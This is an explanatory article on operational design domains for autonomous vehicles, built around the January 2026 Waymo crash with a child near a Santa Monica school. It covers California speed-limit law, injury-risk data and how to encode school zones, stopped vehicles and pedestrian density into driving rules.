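# Operational design domains for autonomous vehicles: building caution around schools, stopped cars and pedestrians into driving policy

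## The Santa Monica crash and the terms needed to discuss it

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, does all the driving without a person at the wheel. Several companies, including Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, run such cars as taxis in American cities. Each design works only under conditions its developer has stated in advance, called its operational design domain. Streets inside the domain can still change a great deal from one hour to the next, as a quiet residential road beside a school does when parents arrive to drop off their children. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child on such a road in Santa Monica, California.

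The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the fullest public account of the crash, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), on 3 March. Shortly before 8:30 a.m., a Jaguar I-Pace operated by Waymo let a passenger out on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of an elementary school. Now empty, the car turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. The weather was clear and the road dry. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, walked towards its front, and quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then got up and walked to the far kerb. She reported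 minor injuries and did not need medical transport.

The Waymo was passing the queue from front to back, so it reached the Suburban before the gap. The Suburban, a large SUV, would have blocked the Waymo's sensors from seeing the girl until she was nearly in the Waymo's lane. Engineers call this kind of blocked view an occlusion. She came from the Waymo's left and the impact was at its right headlight, so she had crossed most of the car's width by the time it reached her.

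The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own inquiry five days after the crash. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), by NHTSA's staff, describes a busier scene, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's account mentions no double-parked SUV, but it does describe a Suburban waiting its turn at a stop sign.

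Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes the mention of double-parking to Waymo's own statements to NHTSA. But the crash report that Waymo filed with the agency, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces as *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane and an SUV in the travel lane, which sounds much more like a queue. The NTSB also had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car itself, so its version is probably more accurate. The two accounts may still be similar, since a parent who lets a child out while waiting in a queue looks a lot like one who has double-parked, and other cars nearby may really have been double-parked.

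The difference would matter to an engineer, though. Double-parked cars outside a school at half past eight are a strong sign that children are getting out, while a queue at a stop sign is very common in a city. A car programmed to slow down for double-parked cars might have driven past the queue without slowing.

The NTSB does not mention the crossing guard or the other children. Santa Monica's police said that the guard was on duty and that the girl entered the road away from the guard and outside a crosswalk. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether the car could detect the guard, or any other child, from its position on 24th Street.

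In its blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo wrote that the pedestrian came out suddenly from behind "a tall SUV", that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, before contact. Waymo's own model estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post does not mention the school, the hour or the speed limit. The NTSB also gives 17 mph but has published no impact speed, so Waymo is so far the only source for the figure of under 6 mph. Waymo also supplied the 6 mph given in the copy of the crash report.

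The remaining discrepancies are small. First responders examined the girl with her parent present and, according to the police, reported no injuries. Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor injuries, and the NTSB agrees. Waymo put the crash at 8:28 and the NTSB at about 8:30, while officers responded at about 8:31, according to the police statement in Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026). All of this could still change, because the NTSB calls its account preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. The city's police also had their own review open when the NTSB's account came out, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

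### The system and its domain

An automated driving system (ADS) was driving the Jaguar. An ADS is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving while the system is engaged, including the sensors, the computers and the programs that run on them. The Jaguar had the fifth generation of Waymo's ADS, which NHTSA estimated was in 3,067 vehicles. When a human driver habitually passes schools too fast, the habit is limited to that driver. If an ADS did the same, every vehicle in the fleet would have the problem, and correcting the system would fix it in all of them.

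Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the scale in J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International. The scale has six levels of driving automation, from none (Level 0) to a car that could drive itself anywhere a person could (Level 5). At Level 2, which includes many driver-assistance features in private cars, a human must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system works only in certain areas or under certain conditions, but within those limits it does all the driving without human help, including bringing the car to a safe stop when something fails.

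The Jaguar had no safety operator on board, so any caution on 24th Street had to come from the ADS. A person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car might feel uneasy at the sight of a school and ease off the accelerator. The Jaguar did have remote assistance, which J3016 defines as information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless car, but such advice cannot replace a driver who is ready to brake. In the NTSB's account, the remote agent's part begins after the impact, when the agent, in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb.

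The "certain conditions" of Level 4 make up the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, places, times, weather and traffic the developer designed the ADS to handle.

- **Territory and vehicle.** In Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with California's utilities commission, the company reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved an expanded ODD on 21 November 2025. The expansion took in further parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and another vehicle model, the Ojai.
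- **Weather.** During a recall in 2026, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service as a stopgap while it developed a full remedy. According to NHTSA, every affected car had the interim update by 20 April.
- **Type of road.** In November 2026 Waymo's cars came off California's freeways under a state order, as FOX 11 Los Angeles reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026).

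These conditions are all fairly coarse. Someone can check them against a map, a forecast or a road classification before the car sets off, which makes an ODD useful to a regulator. But because they are coarse, a car can be in the right city and the right weather and still meet something it handles badly. San Francisco was part of Waymo's service area in December 2025, when a mass power outage hit the city. Many of Waymo's cars blocked the streets, and the company had to suspend service for a time, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

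### Driving policy, and a speed that suits the scene

Inside the ODD, the driving policy is the part of the system that chooses the car's speed and path, including where in the lane to drive. It relies on perception, in which sensors pick up shapes and software labels them as a car, a kerb or a person and estimates how each is moving. The policy uses this information to plan the car's speed and path, and makes a new plan many times a second.

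The driving policy affected the crash on 24th Street in at least two ways. It had the car going at 17 mph alongside a line of stopped vehicles, and it braked hard once the girl appeared. Waymo's blog post is almost entirely about the braking, which was quick and strong according to the company's figures. But how much the braking could help depended on the car's speed when it began. A car at 17 mph covers about 25 feet every second, and the girl was only a few steps from its path when she came into view.

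Contextual caution means slowing down or leaving more room because the surroundings suggest danger, before any collision course exists. Examples include slowing beside a queue of stopped cars outside a school at 8:30 on a Friday, before anyone is in view, and moving slightly to the right, away from the queue. These count even if no child ever steps out. Braking for a child already in the road doesn't, because the danger is visible by then.

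Several facts could have prompted such caution here. The car had let a passenger out in front of the school moments earlier, so the system had access to the car's position and the time of day. The queue was in plain view, and if NHTSA's description is right, children and a crossing guard may have been visible too. The system could not have known from these facts that a girl was about to run out from behind the Suburban, but each of them made it more likely that somebody would.

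Arguments about the crash can easily confuse three questions: whether the car was inside its ODD, whether it was within the speed limit, and whether its speed suited the scene. A yes to the first two does not settle the third. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the Jaguar was outside its ODD. It was daylight, the road was dry, and the car had just completed an ordinary passenger trip. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph stretch, so a car going 17 mph there was well within the limit. One could still argue that this was too fast to pass a row of vehicles with children climbing out of them.

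Driving at the same 17 mph on the same street at six on a Sunday morning would trouble nobody, yet the ODD's boundaries and a fixed limit of 25 mph would be the same on both mornings. The danger at drop-off came from the combination of daylight, a residential street, stopped cars and people on foot, each of which a city taxi has to deal with all day.

Early commentators on the crash tended to confuse these questions. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, whose writer visited the site shortly afterwards, called the car's 17 mph speeding because the limit in front of the school is 15 mph. The NTSB later placed the impact outside the 15 mph stretch, so the charge doesn't hold for the spot where the car hit the girl. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that stretch. The writer's larger complaint still stands, because he argued that with children running about and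 parents waiting in minivans, cars should go past at a "snail's pace" whatever the limit.

A University of San Francisco academic who studies autonomous vehicles told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. That is a fair point in the car's favour, but it concerns the speed limit, and NHTSA is asking whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

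In the car's favour, it was travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit where it hit the girl. The policy may have slowed it down because of the queue, in which case it applied some contextual caution and the question is whether it applied enough. Or the car may have just come round the corner and still been gaining speed, in which case its speed is no evidence of caution. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has explained which it was. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the system's decision-making, and asked separately whether the car was inside its ODD, how the system identifies school zones and how it detects groups of children. The spaces for the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

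College Towns suggests that the car's superhuman abilities may have let it take a tight space slightly faster than a reasonable person would, and also credits those abilities with saving the child. A driver who reacts sooner can probably go a little faster safely. How much faster is hard to say, because a quick reaction only shortens the delay before the brakes come on. The car still needs distance to stop, and on 24th Street it didn't have enough.

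Queues at stop signs are common, and a taxi that crawled past every one would hold up traffic all day, usually with no children nearby. The policy therefore needs a way to distinguish this queue, where the taxi should slow down, from those it can pass normally.

Anyone who builds or judges such a car therefore has to work out what information the speed limit gives the car, describe the risky context in the ODD, and get the car to recognise that context where no sign marks it. The car must then choose a speed based on those cues and on what it cannot see. The next steps are to test whether that speed was cautious enough and to keep the car away from the places and hours where it was not.

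## What a speed limit tells the car and what it leaves out

A speed limit is the easiest precaution for an ADS to follow because it is a number. The car gets the limit from a stored map or a road sign, and the driving policy keeps the car's speed below it. The protection this gives a child on a particular morning depends on where the limit came from.

### How a street gets its limit

Many speed limits in California come from statute. A street in a residence district has a limit of 25 mph even if no engineer has studied it. Police can enforce that limit even where there is no sign, according to the speed limit manual from Caltrans (2026), the state's transport department.

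Elsewhere a traffic engineer usually carries out a survey. The engineer measures the speeds of passing vehicles and works out the 85th-percentile speed, which is the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below. Rounding it to the nearest 5 mph gives a first version of the limit. The engineer may then adjust it, and laws passed in 2021 and 2022 let cities go lower where many people walk or cycle. Santa Monica's traffic engineer, Silver (2025), in *The latest information on updates to Santa Monica speed limits*, gives the example of a street surveyed at 37 mph, which the city once had to post at 40 and can now post at 35. (Under Caltrans's rule 37 would round down to 35 anyway, so 38 would have made a better example.)

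The method assumes, questionably, that most drivers choose a sensible speed and will respect a limit close to it. Caltrans itself quotes figures showing that between 48% and 77% of drivers on urban and suburban roads exceed the posted limit. *Speed Limits*, from Santa Clara County's transport authority (VTA), cites a 2020 University of California review that found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed leads to the fewest crashes. NACTO (2024), an association of city transport officials, quotes the federal manual on traffic signs, under which engineers should also consider parking practices and pedestrian activity along the street.

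For a car outside a school, the timing of the speed survey probably matters more than the percentile chosen. Caltrans tells engineers to base limits on free-flowing, off-peak traffic on an average weekday, generally in daylight and on dry pavement, which excludes the school run by design. It expects drivers to slow down when the road is busy, and describes the posted limit as the maximum "under ideal driving conditions".

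A traffic survey can support radar enforcement of a speed limit for seven years, or for fourteen if a registered engineer finds that the road and its traffic haven't changed much. A limit that stays in place that long can reflect the road's usual conditions fairly well, but not temporary ones, such as children arriving at school at half past eight.

### The boundary on 24th Street

School zones are a partial exception, since their limits can depend on the time of day. California's default limit beside a school is 25 mph while children are arriving or leaving. On a residential street this usually changes nothing, because the limit is already 25 mph all day. A city can lower the limit near the school to 15 mph if the street is residential, has no more than two lanes and has a limit of 30 mph or less on either side of the zone.

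On 24th Street, a 15 mph zone changes to a 25 mph school zone. The NTSB put the impact 40 feet from that boundary, or about two car lengths. The girl came out between the fourth and fifth vehicles in the queue, so that gap was probably about 90 feet back from the stop line. The boundary would then have been beside the second or third vehicle, with parents' cars standing on both sides of it.

The danger did not change at that point. The Suburban would have hidden a child just as well if it had been two car lengths further south, and a child could have got out of a car there just as easily. At 17 mph, the Waymo needed only 1.6 seconds to cover the 40 feet. If the city had ended the 15 mph zone a little further up the street, the same car at the same speed would have been 2 mph over the limit, but the girl would have been no worse off.

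Some commentators think the car was speeding a moment earlier, including Newton, who wrote in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that it was "likely going over the speed limit moments before the crash". They seem to reason that a car doing 17 mph just after the boundary must have been doing about the same just before it.

The car may have been speeding inside the 15 mph zone, but the NTSB gives no speed for it there, and it may still have been accelerating after its turn. A car that entered the zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 20 feet by accelerating gently, at about a tenth of g. The claim is unproven, though the car's own records should settle it. Newton also describes the 15 mph limit as automatic in school zones, but a city has to declare it and put up signs.

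### The duty to go slower than the limit

A driver in California can break the law at a speed well below the limit. The basic speed law, *Section 22350* of the California Vehicle Code (2024), prohibits driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, the visibility, the traffic, and the surface and width of the road. It also prohibits driving at a speed that endangers people or property.

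The limit still matters because it determines who must prove whether a speed was lawful. Under *Vehicle Code section 22351*, a speed within the limit is lawful unless somebody clearly proves that it broke the basic speed law. Above the limit, the driver can avoid a conviction by proving that the speed was safe in the conditions. Lawyers call such a limit "prima facie", meaning that it holds unless evidence shows otherwise. Anyone arguing that 17 mph was unlawful where the Waymo hit the girl would therefore bear the burden of proof.

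A car that only obeys posted limits will rarely get into legal trouble over its speed, but the basic speed law requires more than that. Slowing down without a reason isn't a safe default either, because California forbids driving so slowly that the car blocks normal traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety. So the car needs some basis for deciding when a low speed is necessary.

School-zone rules are also difficult to program, partly because sources describe the hours they cover differently. The current default limit applies while pupils are arriving or departing, "either during school hours or during the noon recess period". In one passage, Caltrans omits "either" and adds a comma before "during school hours", which could make the limit apply throughout school hours. A committee of the Los Angeles City Council (2026) summarised the 15 mph version as applying while children "attend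 or leave school", which could also mean the whole school day.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 382* (2025), which the governor approved on 10 October 2025, clears up part of this. Until the end of 2030 a city or county may choose a 20 mph limit in its school zones. From 1 January 2031, 20 mph becomes the default across the state, but only if one of the following holds:

- a sign reads "speed limit 20 when flashing" and its beacons are flashing;
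- a sign reads "children are present" and children are present;
- a sign gives specific hours, which the local authority chooses.

Under the law, a school zone will normally be the signed part of a road within 500 feet of school grounds. Children count as present when they are going to or leaving the school, or when they are using the grounds and the road has a standard school warning sign. Children behind a fence or other barrier don't count as present.

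Even with these definitions, a car's cameras aren't enough to determine whether children are present. A child with a backpack on the pavement probably counts, but when the cameras detect nobody, a child may still be arriving in the back seat of a parent's car, as the girl in Santa Monica was. A school timetable would help, but it would miss late arrivals, half days and weekend events unless somebody kept it up to date.

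| Words in the law | What a program can check | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "when flashing" | Whether a camera sees the beacon flash | Very little, if the beacon works |
| Specific hours on a sign | The clock and the calendar | Very little |
| "children are present" | The timetable, the fence, any children in view | Whether a child is arriving out of view |
| "weather", "surface and width" | Rain, grip, measured width | How much slower the car should go |
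| "visibility" | How far the sensors can see, and what blocks them | What may be behind the obstruction |
| "endangers the safety of persons" | An estimate of the chance and severity of a collision | How much risk is too much |
| "reasonable or prudent" | Nothing directly | The whole question |

A taxi company could avoid having to work out when "children are present" by treating the lower limit as always in force. Driving 500 feet at 15 mph instead of 25 takes about nine seconds longer, a delay the company could accept near every school at every hour. This approach doesn't work for the basic speed law, because no single speed is prudent everywhere.

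Even if the new 20 mph default had applied where the girl crossed on 24th Street, a car doing 17 mph would still have been within the limit.

European drivers have a similar duty under Article 13 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty in force across most of Europe. They must adapt their speed so that they can stop within their range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. This is closer to something a computer can calculate, since an ADS can measure how far it sees and estimate how quickly it can stop. Deciding what is foreseeable is harder. The lane ahead of the Waymo may have been clear for a long way, and the rule would then have allowed a high speed unless the system counted a child behind the Suburban as foreseeable.

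California has two rules that lower the speed limit to 15 mph where the driver's view is blocked. One applies at an intersection without signals, stop signs or yield signs if, over the last 100 feet of the approach, the driver can't see 100 feet along each of the crossing roads. The other applies at a railway crossing without a flagger or warning signal if the driver can't see 400 feet along the track in both directions. A program with a good map and a model of the car's field of view could check both conditions. But neither rule covers the gaps in a line of stopped cars.

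### Impact speed and injury

A difference of a few miles per hour matters if it changes how badly the car injures a person it hits. The relevant speed is the speed at impact, which is often lower than the travelling speed because the car has braked. The best current American estimates come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) studied 202 crashes, most of them in Michigan, in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian. They fitted curves for the chance of injury at each impact speed, weighting the cases because such databases over-represent severe crashes.

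The table shows the chances for a pedestrian of average age hit by a vehicle of average height. Some figures appear in the study, and the rest follow from its published formulas. "Serious" means level 3 or above on the standard medical injury scale.

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 30% | 10% | under 1% |
| 20 mph | 45% | 19% | 1% |
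| 25 mph | 62% | 32% | 3% |
| 30 mph | 76% | 50% | 7% |

Researchers often treat a 10% chance of serious injury as the upper limit for a safe impact, and on these figures an adult reaches it at 15 mph. This gives some support to the 15 mph school zone and suggests that 25 mph is high for a street full of pedestrians. At one point the paper says the risk of serious injury falls from 67% at 30 mph to 32% at 25 mph. The 67% is probably an error, because it doesn't match the paper's own results, and Michigan Public (2024), a radio station that covered the study, reported a drop from 50% to 32%.

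At 17 mph the formula gives a 13% chance of serious injury, against 10% at 15 mph. The 2 mph that commentators have argued over in Santa Monica would have made a small difference, even if the car had not braked. Braking mattered more, if Waymo's figures are right. For an adult, an impact at 6 mph carries about a 3% chance of serious injury, compared with about 9% at 14 mph, Waymo's estimate of the impact speed with an attentive human driver. The 6 mph estimate is rough because only a small part of the data comes from impacts that slow.

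The height of the vehicle also matters, though it makes little difference below about 19 mph. Between 15 and 35 mph, the chance of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% for a vehicle as tall as the median car in the study, and from 11% to 91% for one as tall as the median pickup. A tall front end hits an adult in the torso and is more likely to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path than up onto the bonnet. An operator that puts its ADS into a taller vehicle would therefore have more reason to keep speeds down, but speed limits don't account for vehicle height.

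None of these figures apply directly to a 9-year-old. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16 because a child's height changes where the vehicle strikes. A front end that hits an adult's legs may hit a small child's chest, so the curve for adults could understate the danger. In their formula, risk rises with age, so entering an age of nine would cut the odds of serious injury by more than half, but that result has no support because the data included no children. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* found that children under ten hit by buses and trucks had 1.78 times the fatality risk of adults in their twenties hit by cars. But that comparison mixes the effect of the vehicle with the effect of age, and it can't give a safe speed for passing a school.

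### Fixed limits and better signals

A fixed limit leaves out a lot, but it is clear and easy to audit. Los Angeles County Department of Public Works' *Speed Limits* describes the purpose of a limit as giving drivers "clear direction" under normal conditions. The NTSB could report within six weeks which limit applied at the point of impact, but what speed would have been prudent there is still an open question. With logs of each car's speed and position, an inspector could check every trip a fleet made past every school in a city.

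This predictability also helps other people. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross has some idea how fast cars will be going, and traffic flows more smoothly when drivers travel at similar speeds. A taxi that slowed sharply for reasons nobody else could see might surprise the driver behind it.

Lower limits should also work better on an ADS than on people. A study cited by Monfort and Mueller found that after Boston cut its default limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2017, there were 29% fewer cases of vehicles exceeding 35 mph, but only 3% fewer of vehicles exceeding 25 mph. Most drivers who had been going a little faster than 25 kept doing so. An ADS that follows its map would keep to the new limit as soon as its operator updated the map. A city could therefore influence the speed of a fleet of such cars fairly strongly by setting the limit, and the main objection to a very low limit is that it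 slows trips when no children are around.

Flashing beacons reduce that problem. Whoever sets the schedule decides when the street is dangerous, so the car only has to detect a light. Caltrans allows the school district and the beacon's operator to agree on longer hours for school events, which a fixed timetable in the car would miss. But the car may see no flashing light because school is out, the lamp has failed, or a parked truck is blocking the view. A cautious car would have to treat a beacon it can't read as if it were flashing, and would need a map to know that the beacon was there.

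Limits with posted hours avoid the problem of a failed lamp. Caltrans is wary of freeway limits that vary by time of day, because they can confuse drivers and are hard to enforce. A computer with an accurate clock would avoid that confusion, but it would need data on school holidays if the sign applied only on school days. Fixed hours also can't adjust to traffic, so a limit that ends at 8:30 would stop applying even if parents were still in the queue.

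The case for published digital maps has become stronger as local rules have multiplied, because an ADS that operates across California needs the correct limit for each place. LADOT's *Implementation of School Safety Zone Speed Limits* (2025) proposed 15 mph limits on 343 street segments beside 201 schools in Los Angeles. *20 Miles Per Hour Prima Facie Speed Limit in School Zones* (Esparza, 2026) records the Fresno council's approval of a 20 mph limit in February 2026. San Bernardino County's *County Approves 20 MPH School Zone Safety Initiative* announced a 20 mph limit there in May 2026.

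Some cities already publish this information. City of Santa Clara's *School Zone 15 MPH Speed Limits* includes a map of its 15 mph streets for residents. A car would need a machine-readable version with the hours and exact ends of each zone. It would also need the date the signs went up, because a new 15 mph school limit has no legal force until then. Santa Monica's latest changes involved 150 signs along 33 miles of road, and crews took several months to put them up. During that time, a map based on the council's votes would have been wrong on many streets.

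A complete and current map would have settled the argument over which speed limit applied on 24th Street, but it would still have given the Waymo a limit of 25 mph where the girl crossed.

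## Writing context into the operational design domain

Developers draft their own ODDs, so a developer who wants more caution outside schools than the speed limit requires can set different rules for the same street at 8:30 on a school day and at noon. The hard part is wording the rules so that a car can follow them and an inspector can check them.

Most of the vocabulary comes from two standards. The first is PAS 1883, a British specification that Khastgir (2020) drew up in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. It contributed to the second, ISO 34503, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published as *Road Vehicles* (2023). The British Standards Institution (BSI) has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to applying ISO 34503 (BSI, *Operational design domain*, 2025). The 2020 edition is still useful because it contains short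 sample ODDs.

### The attribute tree

Both standards sort operating conditions into a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as zones, roads, junctions, crossings and signs. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, airborne dust and smoke, and the car's data connections. Dynamic elements cover whatever moves, including traffic, people and the car itself. Each branch divides further. For example, "scenery" includes "zones", which includes "school zone".

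The developer works down the tree and marks which values the system can handle. One of Khastgir's sample checklists permits motorways but not minor roads, permits asphalt but not cobblestones, and requires at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide. A car with that ODD would not have been allowed on 24th Street, which would almost certainly count as a minor road. The developer can also write the same rules as sentences that begin "we allow" or "we do not allow".

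ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute and lets developers add attributes that the tree lacks. Under its default rule, a developer who includes a zone in the ODD also includes everything inside it that they don't explicitly exclude. Writing "school zones: yes" therefore admits the parents' cars, the queue and the children running between them, even if the developer was thinking only of the sign and the lower speed limit.

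### The world and the part the system is designed for

The operational domain is the full range of conditions that can occur in the world, while the ODD is the part of that range a particular system is designed for. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that engineers often confuse the two. On this view, even the standards' term "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer, because a taxonomy of roads and weather describes the world rather than the conditions a particular car is designed for.

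Shakeri's formal version starts with a list of attributes, A₁ to Aₙ, each with a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is every combination that takes one value from each set:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A statement compares an attribute with a value, as in "road type = motorway". A specification joins statements with "and" and "not", and the ODD is the set of combinations of attribute values that make the specification true. If the only attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is present, the operational domain has six combinations. The ODD of a system designed for motorways without pedestrians contains one of them.

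To monitor its ODD, the car measures the current value of each attribute and checks whether those values satisfy the specification. If the specification omits an attribute, Shakeri's basic assumption is that the system permits all values of that attribute. Under this assumption, an ODD that doesn't mention double-parked vehicles permits any number of them, including outside a school.

ISO also uses the term "target operational domain" for the real conditions where the car will operate. For a taxi service in Santa Monica, these include school drop-off and pick-up. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so the developer has to choose which conditions to include.

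### Encoding a school zone

The standards include "school zone" as an entry, which ISO lists among the fixed zones along with industrial zones and parking lots. Khastgir's definition of an ODD mentions time-of-day restrictions, but the taxonomy in PAS 1883 describes day and night by the amount of light and the position of the sun, so it doesn't distinguish 8:30 on a Friday from 8:30 on a Sunday. PAS 1883 has a category for vulnerable road users, but it doesn't separate children from adults.

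The engineer has to add three things:

1. **A place.** The signed zone is a poor choice, since the 15 mph stretch on 24th Street ended 40 feet before the point of impact. The developer could instead mark every street within 500 feet of the school grounds, whatever the signs show.
2. **A time.** This needs the school's calendar and a window such as 7:45 to 8:45, with some margin for late arrivals.
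3. **The presence of children.** Since the car can't count children who are still inside their parents' cars, it is safer to assume throughout the window that children are there.

The rule might then read "if the car is near a school and it is drop-off time, its speed must be at most 10 mph", where 10 is only a placeholder. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but a simple one like this already fits the grammar, because "if P then Q" means the same as "not (P and not Q)":

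not (near school and drop-off time and not (speed ≤ 10 mph))

A rule about duration, such as "children seen within the last two minutes", fits less easily, because each statement is about a single moment.

This encoding loses any event missing from the calendar, and an out-of-date calendar would also make the car crawl past an empty street.

### Encoding a double-parked vehicle

A double-parked vehicle could go in two places in the tree. Khastgir's category for temporary road structures includes road works, detours and refuse collection, so it covers a bin lorry on its round but not a parent's SUV. The SUV fits better under traffic, which by definition includes parked and stationary vehicles. Neither category distinguishes a car parked at the kerb from one standing in a lane.

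The engineer therefore has to define a double-parked car, perhaps as "a vehicle that has stood in a traffic lane for more than ten seconds and is not waiting for a signal, a sign or other traffic". The last condition keeps cars stopped at a red light from counting as double-parked. But it also excludes the five vehicles on 24th Street, which were queued for a stop sign, even though the Suburban would have blocked the view just as much whatever it was waiting for.

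The engineer could instead define the obstruction by its effect, as any stationary vehicle beside the car's path that is tall enough to hide a person. This includes the Suburban, but also most rows of parked vans and SUVs in the city, so a rule that made the car slow for all of them would slow it on almost every residential street. The rule needs a second condition, such as school hours, to be of much use.

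Both definitions leave out why the vehicle stopped and whether anyone is getting out. In Santa Monica, the girl got out of the car behind the Suburban, so even a perfect description of the Suburban would have been of the wrong vehicle.

### Encoding pedestrian density

PAS 1883 lists "density of agents" as an attribute of traffic but gives it no unit or threshold. It is much more precise about rain, requiring developers to give the intensity in millimetres per hour and state the period and area over which they measured it. The replacement guide may help, since the scope announced in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes extra attributes for vulnerable road users.

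For density, the engineer must choose a unit, a stretch of road to count over, a rule for who counts and a threshold. People per 100 metres of road suits a street, and people per square metre suits a plaza. The stretch matters more than it may seem to. Suppose six people are standing within 20 metres of a school gate and nobody else is nearby:

| Length of road counted | People in it | Density per 100 metres |
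|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 6 | 30 |
| 100 metres | 6 | 6 |
| 200 metres | 6 | 3 |

With a threshold of 10 per 100 metres, the car would slow down only if it measured over the shortest stretch. A threshold means little unless the developer also states the length of the stretch.

In practice, a developer may allow a condition without giving a figure for it. One of Khastgir's examples comes from the Capri project, which ran a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The project's written ODD allows wind up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, but it allows vulnerable road users without limiting their number.

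A density figure is the same for six adults at a bus stop as for six children climbing out of cars. It also leaves out anyone the car can't see, so a row of tall vehicles that hides people can lower the measured density just where the street is more dangerous. On 24th Street, the girl would not have been counted until she came into view.

### Excluding an item or admitting it

Once an item is defined, the developer can exclude it from the ODD, include it with a required behaviour, or include it without specifying a behaviour. The table shows these choices for the Santa Monica scene. It lists the queue separately because public accounts differ on whether any vehicles were double-parked.

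| Item | Excluded | Admitted with a required behaviour | Admitted without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| School zone at drop-off time | The car doesn't enter 24th Street, and the passenger gets out a few streets from the school | The car keeps to a lower speed on both sides of the 15 mph boundary | The car obeys the posted limits of 15 and then 25 mph |
| Double-parked vehicle | The car has to stop or turn back when it detects one | The car slows down and leaves more room | The car steers round it like any other obstacle |
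| Queue at the stop sign | The car can hardly work in a city | The car slows beside the queue if it is near a school at drop-off time | The policy picks the speed, which that morning was 17 mph |
| Pedestrian density above a threshold | The car leaves its ODD when the count gets too high | The car's top speed falls as the count rises | The car responds to each person it detects |

Exclusion is the easiest choice to check, and the right one if the developer can't show that the system can handle the conditions in question. It works best for things the operator knows before the trip, like school hours. It also inconveniences passengers. A ban would have meant a longer walk for the passenger the Waymo had just dropped off, perhaps along the same busy street. Exclusion works much less well for things that appear during the trip, because the car is already among them when it detects them.

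Including an item in the operational design domain with a required behaviour keeps the service running and gives testers something to measure. ISO gives the example of a system allowed to drive at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. But the car must recognise the item, and someone must choose the limit.

It is probably better to put the 10 mph cap in a separate driving requirement that applies in that context, and to use the ODD only to describe the conditions. PAS 1883 treats the car's own speed as an ODD attribute, so the developer could write the cap into the ODD. But a car doing 12 mph would then be outside its ODD, and might begin the procedure for leaving it when it only needed to slow down a little.

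Admitting an item to the domain without comment is reasonable for most of what a taxi encounters. Nobody can write a rule for every bus stop, and a bad rule may be worse than none, as the first definition of double-parking showed. But without a rule, an outsider has no promise to check the car against. Under the permissive assumption, an outsider also can't tell whether the developer considered an item and left it to the driving policy or forgot it. The developer could easily fix this second problem by listing the items it considered.

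For 24th Street, the best choice is probably to include the school zone in the operational design domain at drop-off time with a required speed, and to tighten that requirement where stopped vehicles block the view. Pedestrian density is too unreliable there to use for anything except lowering the speed further.

### The danger is in the combination

A checklist handles this kind of rule badly because it permits or forbids each value separately. Suppose normal driving is too dangerous only when a car is near a school, at drop-off time, with stopped vehicles alongside. These three yes-or-no attributes make eight combinations, and a conditional rule can remove just the dangerous one. A checklist can remove it only by forbidding one of the three values everywhere, such as by banning driving near schools at any hour, which removes four of the eight.

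Khastgir warns that tables can miss dependencies between conditions, such as when a system may use motorways only if it isn't raining. Written sentences can express this exception, but somebody has to think of it first, and the number of possible exceptions grows very quickly.

A checklist of ten attributes with four values each has only 40 lines, but the values can combine in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. An engineer who spent one minute on each combination would need about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine working years, and an eleventh attribute with four values would quadruple that time.

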